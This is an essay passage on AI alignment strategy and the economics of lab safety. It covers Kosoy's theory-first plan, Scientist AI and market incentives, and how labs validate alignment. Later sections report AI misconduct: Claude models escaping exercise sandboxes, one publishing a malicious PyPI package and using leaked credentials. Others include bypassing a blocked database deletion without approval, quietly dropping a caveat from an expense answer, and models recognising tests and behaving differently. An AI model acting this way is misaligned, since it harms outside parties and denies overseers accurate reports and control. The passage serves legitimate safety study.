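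*The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* makes a more specific criticism from within agent foundations, Kosoy's own field. If researchers mathematically define the person an AI should obey as whoever has access to a certain computer terminal, the AI might seize the terminal and then obey only itself. A better definition may exist, but researchers would struggle to know when they had found it, because a philosophical confusion they hadn't noticed could invalidate their reasoning.

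### Kosoy's conditions for building

Kosoy's candidate for such a definition is computational superimitation, or COSI. In 2023, she described Physicalist Superimitation, an earlier proposal, as much more detailed than the general idea of value learning but not detailed enough to implement. *The hard core of alignment* raises the concern that very few people understand COSI's assumptions well enough to question them. It also expresses the hope that Kosoy and her collaborator will not decide on their own that they have specified alignment correctly and then try to build a superintelligence.

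Replying for herself and CORAL, her research group, Kosoy said that she did hope to build superintelligence on COSI or something developed from it, but only under four conditions:

- The theory is much more developed.
- Researchers have tested its assumptions extensively on paper. They might reduce them to a simple core, work out their implications in detail, or connect them with physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology.
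- Researchers have tested the assumptions in practice, by building scaled-down models and studying them with interpretability tools that come out of the theory.
- Waiting for still stronger evidence is infeasible, because other projects are about to produce unaligned superintelligence and refuse to coordinate on a pause.

The exchange dates from 2025 or later, since the post discusses Scientist AI, which was published in 2025. Kosoy had written in 2023 that step 2 had a long way to go, and her first condition implies that it was still unfinished at the time of the exchange.

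The fourth condition means that Kosoy's group might build a superintelligence before it was as sure of the theory as it would like. She said she would support a global moratorium that applied to her group, but without one she would not promise to wait for an academic consensus that she expects never to come. Labs also cite competition as a reason not to wait for better theory, as the Anthropic essay on "bumpers" does. Kosoy can answer that the other three conditions require far more understanding than any lab has, but her group would have to judge for itself whether it had met them.

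### If capability work does not stop

The conservative plan fails if somebody else builds unaligned transformative AI first, but Kosoy argues that it "allows for graceful degradation". If the halt fails, theorists will have contributed less to the danger than a lab that kept finding new capabilities, because only some theoretical results help people build more capable AI, and somebody usually has to turn those results into a working system first. An incrementalist lab's advances already work, so they are more dangerous if they leak. Kosoy also hopes that if dangerous advances came only from solid theory, their risks would be easier to see and avoid.

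But even if theoretical work does little harm, a half-finished theory might be no use when unaligned AI arrives. An imperfect monitor could already be running by then, which is DeepMind's reason for preferring cruder methods. The choice depends heavily on how much time remains. Kosoy expected powerful AI to take longer than Christiano or Yudkowsky did, because she thought AI still lacked several key human abilities, each of which would need a qualitative advance. The sooner powerful AI arrives, the more her plan depends on the halt.

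### Waiting for smarter people, or indefinitely

Yudkowsky also wants people to stop advancing AI, but he would use the pause to raise human intelligence, because he doesn't expect theory or experiments on weak systems to solve alignment. When Kosoy asked how these more intelligent people would solve it, Yudkowsky said they could do it however they liked, once they had stopped expecting things to work that sometimes fail. He added that if they still needed his hints, they should wait and augment their intelligence further.

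Kosoy knows of no serious plan for substantially raising adult intelligence. She thinks selecting for intelligence across generations looks more feasible but would take too long. Most countries probably prohibit the human experiments that a faster approach would need, and those laws would be hard to change quickly.

She also doubts that augmentation would be safe. Ordinary people are a reasonably aligned starting point, but the brain is "a giant undocumented mess of spaghetti code", and a change that raised intelligence might also alter a person's values. Augmented people would have an incentive to hide any change in their values. The transhumanist plan therefore has a problem similar to deceptive alignment, since other people would have to judge the motives of someone smarter than they are.

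One participant in the discussion expected serious trouble only when augmented people could reliably outwit the police. Another inferred that a gain of a few standard deviations, or a slow change that had time to spread through the population, would pose little danger if it didn't shift people's values. But such a gain might not be enough to solve alignment, and a slow change has the time problem Kosoy raised.

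The Butlerian metastrategy avoids both theory and augmentation by postponing transformative AI indefinitely. Kosoy thinks building a defence system without such AI would probably be much harder than solving the technical alignment problem. The system would have to prevent anyone from creating unaligned AI, because no aligned AI would exist to fight it. Even if the plan succeeded, people would give up the enormous value that aligned AI could bring. Her conservative plan also begins with a halt, but that halt only has to last until the theory and tests are complete.

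### Scientist AI as an intermediate position

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. This plan doesn't depend on stopping everyone first. The paper appeals to the precautionary principle, under which people should evaluate a risk carefully before taking it if the possible harm is extreme and nobody knows how likely it is. It applies this argument mainly to AI agents, which pursue goals in the world.

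They describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the ability to act. They argue that an AI needs all three to cause the losses of control they fear, so removing one should prevent most of those losses. Their design tries to remove goals and severely limits the ability to act. One part of the system generates theories to explain its data, and another uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. The system is meant to express uncertainty when several theories fit the data.

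Researchers would pursue the plan's short-term and long-term parts at the same time. In the short term, they would adapt an existing frontier model into a guardrail that estimates how much harm an agent's proposed action might do and blocks the action if the risk is too high. In the long term, they would train a new system from scratch, so that it would not acquire human tendencies or the goals that training rewards in today's models. Bengio and colleagues call this "anytime preparedness", because the best safeguard so far would always be available. Shah and colleagues use similar reasoning for DeepMind's plan.

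The short-term guardrail still depends on the methods that the long-term plan is meant to replace. It starts from a model trained to imitate people, and it must be at least as capable as the agent it guards, so it has to improve as agents do. The long-term system is closer to Kosoy's plan because its designers want a mathematical reason to trust it. They think more computing power makes agents more dangerous, but they expect it to make this system safer, because the system's training has one correct solution and more computation brings the system closer to that solution.

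Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, began work on the idea in June 2025. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) described LawZero's plan to use the system to block risky actions by agents. The mathematical argument followed in July 2026. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) called it "a fundamental shift in the development of safe AI".

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes labeling most training text as a claim that somebody made, and having the system, called the Predictor, assess separately whether the claim is true. If a person writes that they want power, the Predictor should learn that the person wrote it and try to explain why, without acquiring that goal itself. Training would never reward the Predictor for its answers' effects on the world. The Predictor could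 still predict those effects, and a separate guardrail could use the predictions to withhold an answer.

They count a Predictor as dangerous if it would raise the odds of a specified harm above a chosen limit even with the guardrail in place. Their main result is an upper bound:

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

If possible Predictors are grouped by how far their answers depart from the ideal ones, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training. Training can multiply that share by at most C. As an invented example, if R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

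Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a serious harm would require many wrong safety judgements that fit together. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users, with 100 critical moments in its conversations with each. If each error occurred in one Predictor in a hundred, independently of the others, the share of Predictors making all 10,000 errors would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They stress that this figure is an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. In practice, one false belief, such as that flattery is harmless, might produce thousands of these errors together. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards harmful effects, but this is an argument about how training should behave, and the proof assumes a limit on C.

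Nobody can directly compute R or C in practice. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors, but a failed search would not prove the claim. The paper specifies what the method for sorting claims from facts must achieve, but it doesn't provide a finished algorithm and leaves much of the testing to future work. The argument also excludes misuse and harm from honest mistakes. By the standard of Kosoy's step 2, the paper is a serious proposal with important assumptions not yet established. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale.

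Another difficulty, according to *The hard core of alignment*, is that systems trained only to predict may be safer but are "much less useful" than agents. Bengio and colleagues expect these predictive systems to help with scientific research and supervise agents. A user could also turn a Predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers, but the 2026 safety argument does not cover agents built this way. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and controls over the whole system.

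## The charge that labs stop at safety that pays

Kosoy charges that labs use an "economic criterion," under which an AI counts as aligned once it follows its designer's intent closely enough to be a profitable product. This charge would apply even if the incrementalist plan were sound.

### The economic criterion

The criterion is one possible standard for the validation step in the incrementalist loop. A lab that used it would fix the faults that drove customers away, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's flattery, and put off fixing the rest.

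Kosoy's evidence in 2023 was how labs dealt with jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse) and hallucinations (falsehoods a model presents as fact). The labs patched these problems as well as they could but had no general solution to some of them. Kosoy argued that the labs' products were demonstrably misaligned in some sense and that the labs kept building more capable ones anyway, though she did not consider the problems important in themselves. Under the loop, a lab may build a more capable model only after the repair has passed validation.

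An incrementalist could dispute that these faults amount to failed validation. On Christiano's definition of alignment, a model that hallucinates may be trying to help and getting the facts wrong, and a jailbreak usually needs a user who tries to defeat the model's training. But a lab that gives this answer should say which faults would stop a launch. If it decides case by case, outsiders can't tell its standard from the economic criterion. Kosoy offered the charge as her impression of the labs. The pauses in training that OpenAI announced in 2026 are evidence against the strongest form of it.

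Kosoy also thinks the criterion would be a poor guide for a lab that applied it sincerely. Suppose AI agents do what people want because they know people can switch them off. They would be profitable, and companies would hand over more and more of the economy to them. At some point the agents would no longer need to comply, and their behaviour could change abruptly. This could happen even if their capabilities had grown smoothly, so moving in small steps would not have protected anyone. Even if some problems appeared beforehand, she expects that people would find it very hard to stop because so much money would depend on the agents.

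### What Christiano accepts

Christiano defends learning by trial and error but accepts the charge's main premise that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he observed that people usually solve technical problems by fixing failures, and often settle disagreements about method slowly, by seeing what works. If products sell without alignment, reality won't "force us" to learn this way until it is too late.

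His conclusion is surprisingly close to Kosoy's. He wrote that people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the most general questions, because feedback from failures won't settle them. Researchers can still learn from failures they produce on purpose, but customers don't ask for such experiments, so somebody has to decide to fund them.

To get from Christiano's premise to Kosoy's charge, a critic needs an argument about what a profit-seeking company would choose. A company may do more work than its products require, out of conviction or because it expects the extra work to benefit it later.

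### Private and social stopping points

The argument has four steps:

1. Customers pay for reliability that they can see.
2. A catastrophe is unlikely in any one year, may come long after the decisions that caused it, and would mostly harm people outside the company.
3. A company can lose no more than its own value.
4. A company that maximises profit will therefore stop buying safety before the point at which the public would want it to stop.

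*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an early essay by an OpenAI researcher, contains good evidence about customers. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, to follow instructions, and human evaluators preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Alignment improved the product in this case, but the essay also describes one in which safety measures may have hurt adoption. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions that blocked some legitimate uses, and competitors with fewer restrictions were more widely adopted. The products differed in other ways too, so the restrictions may not have been the cause. The essay estimates that even a 10 per cent loss of performance might be prohibitive in a competitive market.

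The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the point about catastrophes more generally. Companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many of the possible harms from AI fall on third parties. Competition weakens this incentive further, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one.

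An invented example shows how large the gap could be. Suppose a lab is worth $1tn and is considering two safety measures that cost $100m each. Measure A makes its product more reliable and brings in $300m this year. Measure B does nothing for customers but lowers the chance of a catastrophe five years from now that would destroy the lab and cost the world $100tn.

If B lowers that chance by 0.005 percentage points, it is worth $5bn to society (0.005 per cent of $100tn). The lab can lose only its own $1tn, so B is worth $50m to the lab. B costs $100m, so the lab buys only A. Even managers who knew the risk exactly and cared only about the company's long-run value could turn B down, although its benefit to society is fifty times its cost.

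### Following incentives without being short-sighted

If B works better and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points, it saves the lab an expected $500m. Companies usually value money in five years less than money now, but even at a high discount rate of 20 per cent a year, the $500m is worth about $200m today. That is twice what B costs, so the lab buys B even though no customer will ever notice it.

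A participant in the discussion of *a rocket interpretability analogy*, a post about why so much alignment research goes into interpretability, replied that incentives strongly shape companies such as Amazon and Facebook, but their leaders often accept what looks like wasted effort because they expect it to pay off years later. The participant suggested that AI companies could likewise regard safety research as an investment in problems they will face in future. More cynically, this research might also help them attract talent and look responsible to regulators.

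The reply is right that a lab can follow the economic criterion and still plan beyond its next release. In the example, the lab would buy the stronger version of B at any discount rate below about 38 per cent. But it would not buy the weaker version even if it didn't discount the future at all, because that version would still be worth only $50m to it. A company may buy too little safety because it is short-sighted or because the harm falls on other people, and the second reason applies even to a far-sighted company.

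Companies may also find it hard to be far-sighted about safety in particular. The same participant thought that leaders rarely have good long-term vision for every part of a business, and that the parts they neglect drift back towards pursuing immediate rewards. Another participant argued that organisations tend to underfund work whose benefits are large but diffuse and hard to attribute. B is work of this kind. If it succeeds, no catastrophe happens, but probably none would have happened anyway, so no manager can cite the result when asking for next year's budget.

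### Economic models of profit and safety

The example assumes that A pays and takes the cost and effect of each measure as given. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how much safety a company would choose when accidents hurt its profits. In the model, one company provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training and then bargains with each agency over the price of access. Each agency can then add its own safety training before it competes for customers.

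Tsoy writes an agency's cost per unit of output as a + b/n<sup>β</sup>, where n is the effective amount of safety data, a is the cost that would remain with perfect training, b is how much accidents matter, and β is how quickly training reduces them. Each further batch of data saves less than the last, so a business eventually stops because the next batch would cost more than it saves. In an invented case where β is one half and accidents cost an agency $8m a year, four times as much data would reduce that to $4m, and another fourfold increase would reduce it only to $2m.

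Competition generally led the agencies to spend more on safety than would have maximised the industry's total profit. The provider could spend too little, because it had to share the gains from a safer model with the agencies. Labs are in the provider's position when they sell access to their models, so Tsoy's result suggests they may underinvest even in safety that customers want. The result also counts against a simple version of the charge, because the profit motive produces a good deal of safety in Tsoy's economic model. But Tsoy deliberately left out catastrophic risks and considered only everyday errors that more training data can reduce.

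In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) models misaligned AI and includes a loss that everybody shares. Companies in the model give computing capacity to AI agents, which divert some of it to an unauthorised task. A coding agent, for example, might use it to pass a performance test without producing working software. The agent values both the company's expected profit and its own score on the task. When agents divert more capacity, less useful AI work is available, so companies want fewer workers to go with it and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining AI work more profitable, which gives the agent a reason to do more of it. Market prices therefore partly restrain misaligned AI.

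The restraint is weaker when diversion also raises the chance of a shared loss. If the loss happens with probability q and a fraction ρ of output survives it, companies can expect to keep a share 1 − q + ρq of their profits. For example, with a 10 per cent chance of losing half of output, that share is 95 per cent. Useful work is then worth 5 per cent less to the agent, while the agent's score on the unauthorised task is worth as much as before. The agent therefore diverts more, which makes the shared loss more likely. The economy can settle with agents diverting either a little or a lot.

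In Pinter's model, investors allow for the common loss in what they will pay, but each treats its probability as fixed because a single investor hardly affects it. Together they may therefore build too much AI capacity. With one industry, under the conditions Pinter sets out, a small coordinated cut in capacity makes people better off. In an example with two industries, the result can reverse, because expanding AI in one industry can raise prices in the other and draw its agents back to useful work. Spending more on verification without building less capacity would not necessarily help people. Moving some money from capacity to verification could, and that is close to what critics want labs to do.

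As an exploratory exercise, Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible values for the one-industry model, and their central answers implied little diversion and little extra danger from the common loss. The restraint from prices also depends on the agent caring somewhat about the company's profits. Lower wages would give an agent that cared only about its own score no reason to work.

### How much safety would be enough

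These models describe what companies do when left alone, while Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asked what society ought to spend. In his model, people decide how much of their income to consume and how much to spend on reducing a single risk of extinction. At the best level of spending, the last dollar does as much good in either use. This gives

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

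where s is the share of national income that goes to reducing the risk, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, δ is the risk itself, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. US agencies commonly value a life at about $10m, or roughly 180 years of average consumption. With a 1 per cent risk and a cautious 0.01 for η, the right-hand side is 1.8 per cent, so people should spend a little under 1.8 per cent of national income.

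Jones then modelled more explicitly how spending reduces the risk. In his main case, the risk of extinction is 1 per cent over ten years, and money could remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's national income would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of income every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and the best amount averaged 8.1 per cent of income. It was zero in about a third of them, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

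The wide range is a reason not to take any single figure literally. Nobody has measured how much extinction risk a dollar removes, and if alignment needs long chains of research in which each step waits for the last, more money may reduce risk less than Jones assumes. He also assumes that developers will keep building AI, so his estimate doesn't address whether they should stop. The more robust result is that the case for large spending does not depend on caring about future generations, since Jones's main estimates give them no weight. When he assumed that people give modest weight to a future population the size of today's, the average rose to 18.4 per cent.

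People at the labs would also die in such a catastrophe, but in the invented example their interest in surviving adds little to the company's incentive. Suppose the lab has 5,000 employees who each value their life at $10m. The stronger version of B is then worth $5,000 to each of them, or $25m altogether, compared with the $500m that it saves the company. Jones's totals are so large because they include the lives of billions of other people, which a lab has no commercial reason to count.

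Jones concluded that labs' actions have "huge externalities", effects on others that a company doesn't pay for. He thought that without intervention the outcome would almost certainly be inefficient, meaning some other arrangement could make someone better off and nobody worse off. He told Gilson (2026), in an interview with Stanford's business school, that spending 1 per cent of US national income would come to more than $310bn a year. He compared the labs' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab races because it reasons that the others will race whatever it does and that it may be safer than they are.

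A catastrophe that destroyed all the labs would be an unusual externality, because it would also harm the companies that caused it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) builds its model of the race on this feature. In the invented example, if the catastrophe would destroy all five labs, each worth $1tn, the weaker version of B would be worth $250m to them together before discounting. They could profitably share the $100m cost. But each would gain more if the others paid, so they would need an agreement that all of them would keep.

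In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) considers how the amount of safety a technology needs could change as it becomes more powerful. He defines the safety tax as the ratio of spending on safety to spending on capability, so a 10 per cent tax means $10 on safety for every $100 on capability. Some problems have a solution that developers can keep applying cheaply once it is found, such as error-correcting codes for noisy signals. With others, such as computer security, new dangers keep appearing. Most technologies have problems of both kinds, and he expects that the tax they need will typically rise to a peak while the research is unfinished and then settle at a lower level.

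He thinks how hard it is for developers to invest enough in safety depends most on how high the tax peaks, then probably on how suddenly the peak arrives and how long it lasts. If the tax never had to exceed 0.1 per cent, they would find it fairly easy. If safety ever needed a thousand times as much investment as capability, they would need very serious coordination. After a large jump in capability, almost all new work might have to go into safety for a while.

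This makes labs' past success hard to interpret. Suppose today's systems need a 10 per cent tax, and customers' demand for reliability leads labs to accept exactly that much. A lab that followed the economic criterion and a lab that followed the incrementalist loop would look the same. Their behaviour would differ only once the required tax rose above what customers pay for. Cotton-Barratt adds that safety is a matter of degree, so there is a different curve for each level of risk that people will accept. For AI the curves may be far apart, because researchers don't know how hard the problem is.

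### Moving the stopping point

If labs do only the safety work that is profitable, governments and researchers can try to make more of that work profitable. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* recommends looking for "alignment windfalls", methods that serve the public in the long term and benefit the company in the short term. InstructGPT is arguably an example. This approach needs no new laws, but it works only where such methods exist, and Christiano's premise suggests that they won't cover the whole problem.

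Reputation gives labs a reason to avoid harms that people can trace to them, such as GPT-4o's flattery. But when harm is slow or diffuse, customers have nobody obvious to blame, and after a large enough catastrophe a lab would have worse problems than a damaged reputation.

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one causes, can make a lab count losses that would otherwise fall on other people. Suppose an accident would cost others $20bn and the lab $1bn in lost sales. A $100m measure that lowers the chance of the accident by one percentage point saves the lab an expected $10m without liability and $210m with it, so the measure is worth buying only if the lab is liable. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) asks whether AI companies could pay damages of about $20bn, and suggests that insurers could cover most or all of that amount. A company with too few assets to compensate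 its victims would be "judgment-proof", and so would take too little care.

For the $100tn catastrophe, even a lab worth $1tn is judgment-proof. It already stands to lose everything, and a court can't take more than that, so liability gives it no extra reason to buy B. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes borrowing from the law on nuclear power. Developers would be liable for the most serious AI accidents without anyone having to prove fault, but only up to a cap, so that insurers would be willing to cover them. The paper defends the cap partly by arguing that a company's solvency limits its liability in practice anyway.

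Lawmakers can also weaken a lab's incentive to be careful. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes to protect developers from some lawsuits over harm users cause by misusing their models. One variant would limit the protection to smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500m in property damage. Developers would still face the threat of lawsuits over larger incidents, but only up to the amount they could pay.

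Courts usually act after the harm, so *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that liability needs to be combined with regulation. A government could pay labs to adopt B. The weaker version is worth $50m to the lab before discounting, so a subsidy of a little over $50m would be enough, and society would gain $5bn. Jones has suggested funding safety research with a tax on the chips that train AI. A government could also require B. Every lab would then bear the cost, so none would lose customers to a competitor that skipped B.

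In Tsoy's model, minimum standards raised spending on safety, but strict ones lowered profits and might slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market. Someone who fears a catastrophe may consider slower adoption a benefit. Foreign competition is a more serious difficulty, because governments may hesitate to burden their own labs if they think other countries won't do the same. A regulator would also have to know that B works. In the example, the reduction in risk is given, but a real lab has to estimate it from tests, and requiring those tests would add little safety if a misaligned model could pass them.

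## Can a lab tell whether its model is aligned?

The incrementalist loop is only as safe as its third step, validation. A lab that rejects an aligned model by mistake loses time, but if it approves a misaligned one, it will use that model as the starting point for the next advance, and probably have the model's help in finding it. The "bumpers" essay from Anthropic expects the first AI systems able to automate research to take on important alignment projects. A misaligned model in that role could sabotage the work without anyone noticing.

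A lab can judge a model by what it does or by what happens inside it, and Kosoy sees problems with both. Good behaviour is weak evidence, because a model with quite different aims might behave just as well while people are watching. Tools for reading a model's motives would give better evidence, but they would have to detect any unintended motive, and the lab would need them before it finished its first pass of the loop. In 2023 Kosoy thought researchers were far from having such tools. She also asked how anyone would know that a proposed tool worked without a theory behind it or another reliable measurement to compare it with.

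Passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is aligned if the model can recognise the test. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its new model is misaligned. An aligned model always passes the lab's tests, and a misaligned one passes one time in ten. A pass then lowers the chance of misalignment to about 1.1 per cent. But suppose a misaligned model also has a 90 per cent chance of recognising the tests and behaving well throughout. It will then pass 91 per cent of the time, and a pass lowers the chance of misalignment only from 10 per cent to about 9.2 per cent.

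### Deceiving on purpose and passing by accident

In deceptive alignment, a system tries to appear aligned because it has worked out that this serves its own goals. It could behave well everywhere until it no longer had to, so it doesn't need to recognise tests. The agents in Kosoy's example, for instance, obey only while people can switch them off.

A model can also pass a lab's tests for the wrong reasons without deceiving anybody. Suppose a lab trains a coding assistant to ask before it deletes files. The assistant might learn to ask whenever a deletion could hurt the user, or whenever a request resembles the ones in training. Both versions pass the tests and behave differently only on unfamiliar kinds of tasks. Kosoy adds that some behaviour may be too complicated for people to interpret.

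More varied tests help a lot in catching a misaligned model that passes by accident, because it isn't hiding its misalignment and testers only have to think of a situation that reveals it. They help less against a deceptive model, which can adapt to each new test it recognises.

### What the tests missed in 2026

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of a failed validation. It covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open.

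In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install software, so that its target would install it. The model spent much of the session trying to get an account there, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, all apparently scanners run by security companies. One scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

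In June, Anthropic (2026) had rated this model's alignment risk "very low". It had found the model roughly comparable to the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 in behavioural tests before release. After the incidents, the company conceded that its auditing "did not warn us". Its testers had never tried an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real and had no intended solution within the permitted targets.

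The company at first attributed the incidents to the faulty set-up, because the models' written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation. It later concluded that it should not have relied only on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. To find out more, Anthropic ran several experiments on the record of the Mythos 5 session:

- Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own. The copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly done so for about 1 per cent.
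- They replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to its plan, with added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went on to act outside its sandbox about 45 per cent of the time with or without the evidence.
- They inserted a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet. The model then never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.
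- They reminded the model which systems it was allowed to touch. It stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, and 40 per cent of the time if the reminder came three turns earlier.

Anthropic describes the faults as biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign that the model had a goal beyond the exercise, tried to conceal what it did, or was aware of being dishonest. But the model's answers to follow-up questions were sometimes contradictory, and it admitted possible harm 27 per cent of the time when the question was described as a private note that its operators would not read, against 13 per cent otherwise. This looks less like deceptive alignment than like Kosoy's other worry, that a model's real reasons may differ from the ones people read in its output.

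The biased reasoning would also have caused one of the company's new monitors to miss the Mythos 5 incident. This monitor reads a model's reasoning after the event, and on that basis it wrongly judged the harm to be simulated. Monitors that watch actions and block them as they happen caught such behaviour reliably.

An incrementalist can point out that the lab found the fault and turned it into a test. In a replica of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, so a thorough enough audit could have caught the problem before release. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, misbehaved in roughly 30 per cent of runs across the new tests. The lower figure is hard to interpret because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in the replica.

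The search for other incidents was less reassuring about the lab's ability to notice failures in its own records. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases but missed one from January. The company found that case in August and then searched about 481 million transcripts, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. This search found no other case as severe. That is decent evidence about conduct on that scale, but it depends on one Claude model recognising another's misconduct.

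### Models that know they are being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July, includes measurements of this by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI gave the model chances to undermine AI safety research. Opus 5 mentioned that it might be under test 9.8 per cent of the time in one set of tests and 2.8 per cent of the time in another.

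Those figures are low mainly because AISI had made its tests more realistic. When AISI showed Opus 5 pairs of records, one from real use and one a synthetic imitation, and asked which was which, the model was right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Opus 4.7, an earlier model, had scored 72 per cent and Mythos 5 88 per cent. A model can therefore be good at recognising tests but rarely write about it. AISI warned that it is unclear whether models can act on such recognition without mentioning it, and that some evidence suggests they can.

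*Section 4a*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's assessment of its model Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29 per cent of audit transcripts, the model privately considered that it might be under test. AllThings.How, also reporting Anthropic's findings second-hand, wrote that Opus 4.7 mentioned evaluation in fewer than 1 per cent of the transcripts in a basic audit. But when researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with evaluation awareness, the model's deceptive behaviour increased by more than it had in earlier models. If that is right, some of the model's good conduct depended on its suspicion that it was being tested.

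Researchers can't always tell whether models are becoming more aware that they are being tested. The blogger thezvi noted in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the model mentioned evaluation more often than recent predecessors, while results from Petri, an automated tool that puts models through invented scenarios, suggested the opposite.

Anthropic's main answer is to test in real sandboxes and on its real code, starting from real working sessions in which a model would have had a good chance to do damage. It thinks evaluation awareness is unlikely to have seriously undermined its conclusions about Opus 5. This is plausible for tests that the model can't distinguish from ordinary work. But testers can imitate the files and tools of ordinary work much more easily than its stakes. AISI found that all the models it tested could reliably tell its sabotage tests from real use when asked, partly because real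 work rarely offers such dramatic opportunities for sabotage.

Behavioural tests still provide some information. AISI also started models partway through work that was already undermining safety research, to see whether they would carry on. Opus 5 actively continued in 2 of 1,482 samples (0.1 per cent), and Mythos 5 in 13.6 per cent. Mythos 5's reasoning also did not match its output in 15.6 per cent of cases, compared with 1.6 per cent for Opus 5. These results appeared six days before the company disclosed the first incidents, and Mythos 5, the model that stood out in them, was responsible for the worst incident. Nobody could have predicted the PyPI upload from this test, because it covered sabotaging research and not attacking outsiders, but the results do suggest that a model's faults may show up in more than one setting.

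### Reading a model's internal states

Interpretability tools offer evidence that doesn't depend on what a model writes. Anthropic's main tool in 2026 was the natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's internal activity at a given point in a text into a short written description. A Claude-based investigator compared these descriptions with Opus 5's visible reasoning, mostly in transcripts that other monitors had already flagged.

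In one case the model was auditing expenses and noticed that two rules overlapped, so adding both charges would count the same receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both and note the overlap. At the same point the tool produced descriptions such as "maybe the grader is lenient", though nobody had told the model that anyone would grade its work. The final answer gave the double-counted total and left out the note.

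In another case, a user asked the model to delete rows from a live database. A policy blocked the deletion, and the model's reasoning listed two options, using a workaround or handing the job back to the user. It used the workaround. Just before that, the tool's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as having already approved, though the user had not.

These are the kind of discrepancies that Kosoy wanted tools to find. But the method has serious limits. The autoencoder can "confabulate", or fluently describe something that isn't there. Anthropic applied it largely to an early version of Opus 5, not the version it released. In the Mythos 5 investigation, the tools only weakly suggested that the model's statements were more confident than its internal state. Anthropic's conclusions about that incident relied more on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions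 than on the interpretability results, because researchers have less experience with interpretability tools.

The company partly answered Kosoy's question about checking the tools by using a second one, which measures how closely a model's internal activity resembles the activity that usually precedes a particular word. When both tools indicated the same concept, researchers treated this as meaningful evidence that the concept was present. Agreement makes a random error less likely, but both tools measure the same internal activity, and there is no proof that a dangerous motive would take a form that either can detect.

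Labs can check a model better when they already know what is wrong with it. The "bumpers" essay refers to a first major trial of alignment audits, in which several independent methods revealed important facts about a model's alignment that ordinary behavioural tests did not readily show. These methods included dictionary learning, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can try to name, and prompting the model to write as something other than its usual assistant character. The trial is evidence that such audits can work, at least under what Anthropic called relatively favourable circumstances.

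### Repairing what a lab can measure

A lab that can measure a failure well can now repair it quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set AI agents to work on ten known problems: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to improve small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

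Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each on a single chip for about half an hour and shared the results. They could not copy answers from a stronger model. For each benchmark, success was the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

c = (s − s<sub>0</sub>) / (1 − s<sub>0</sub>)

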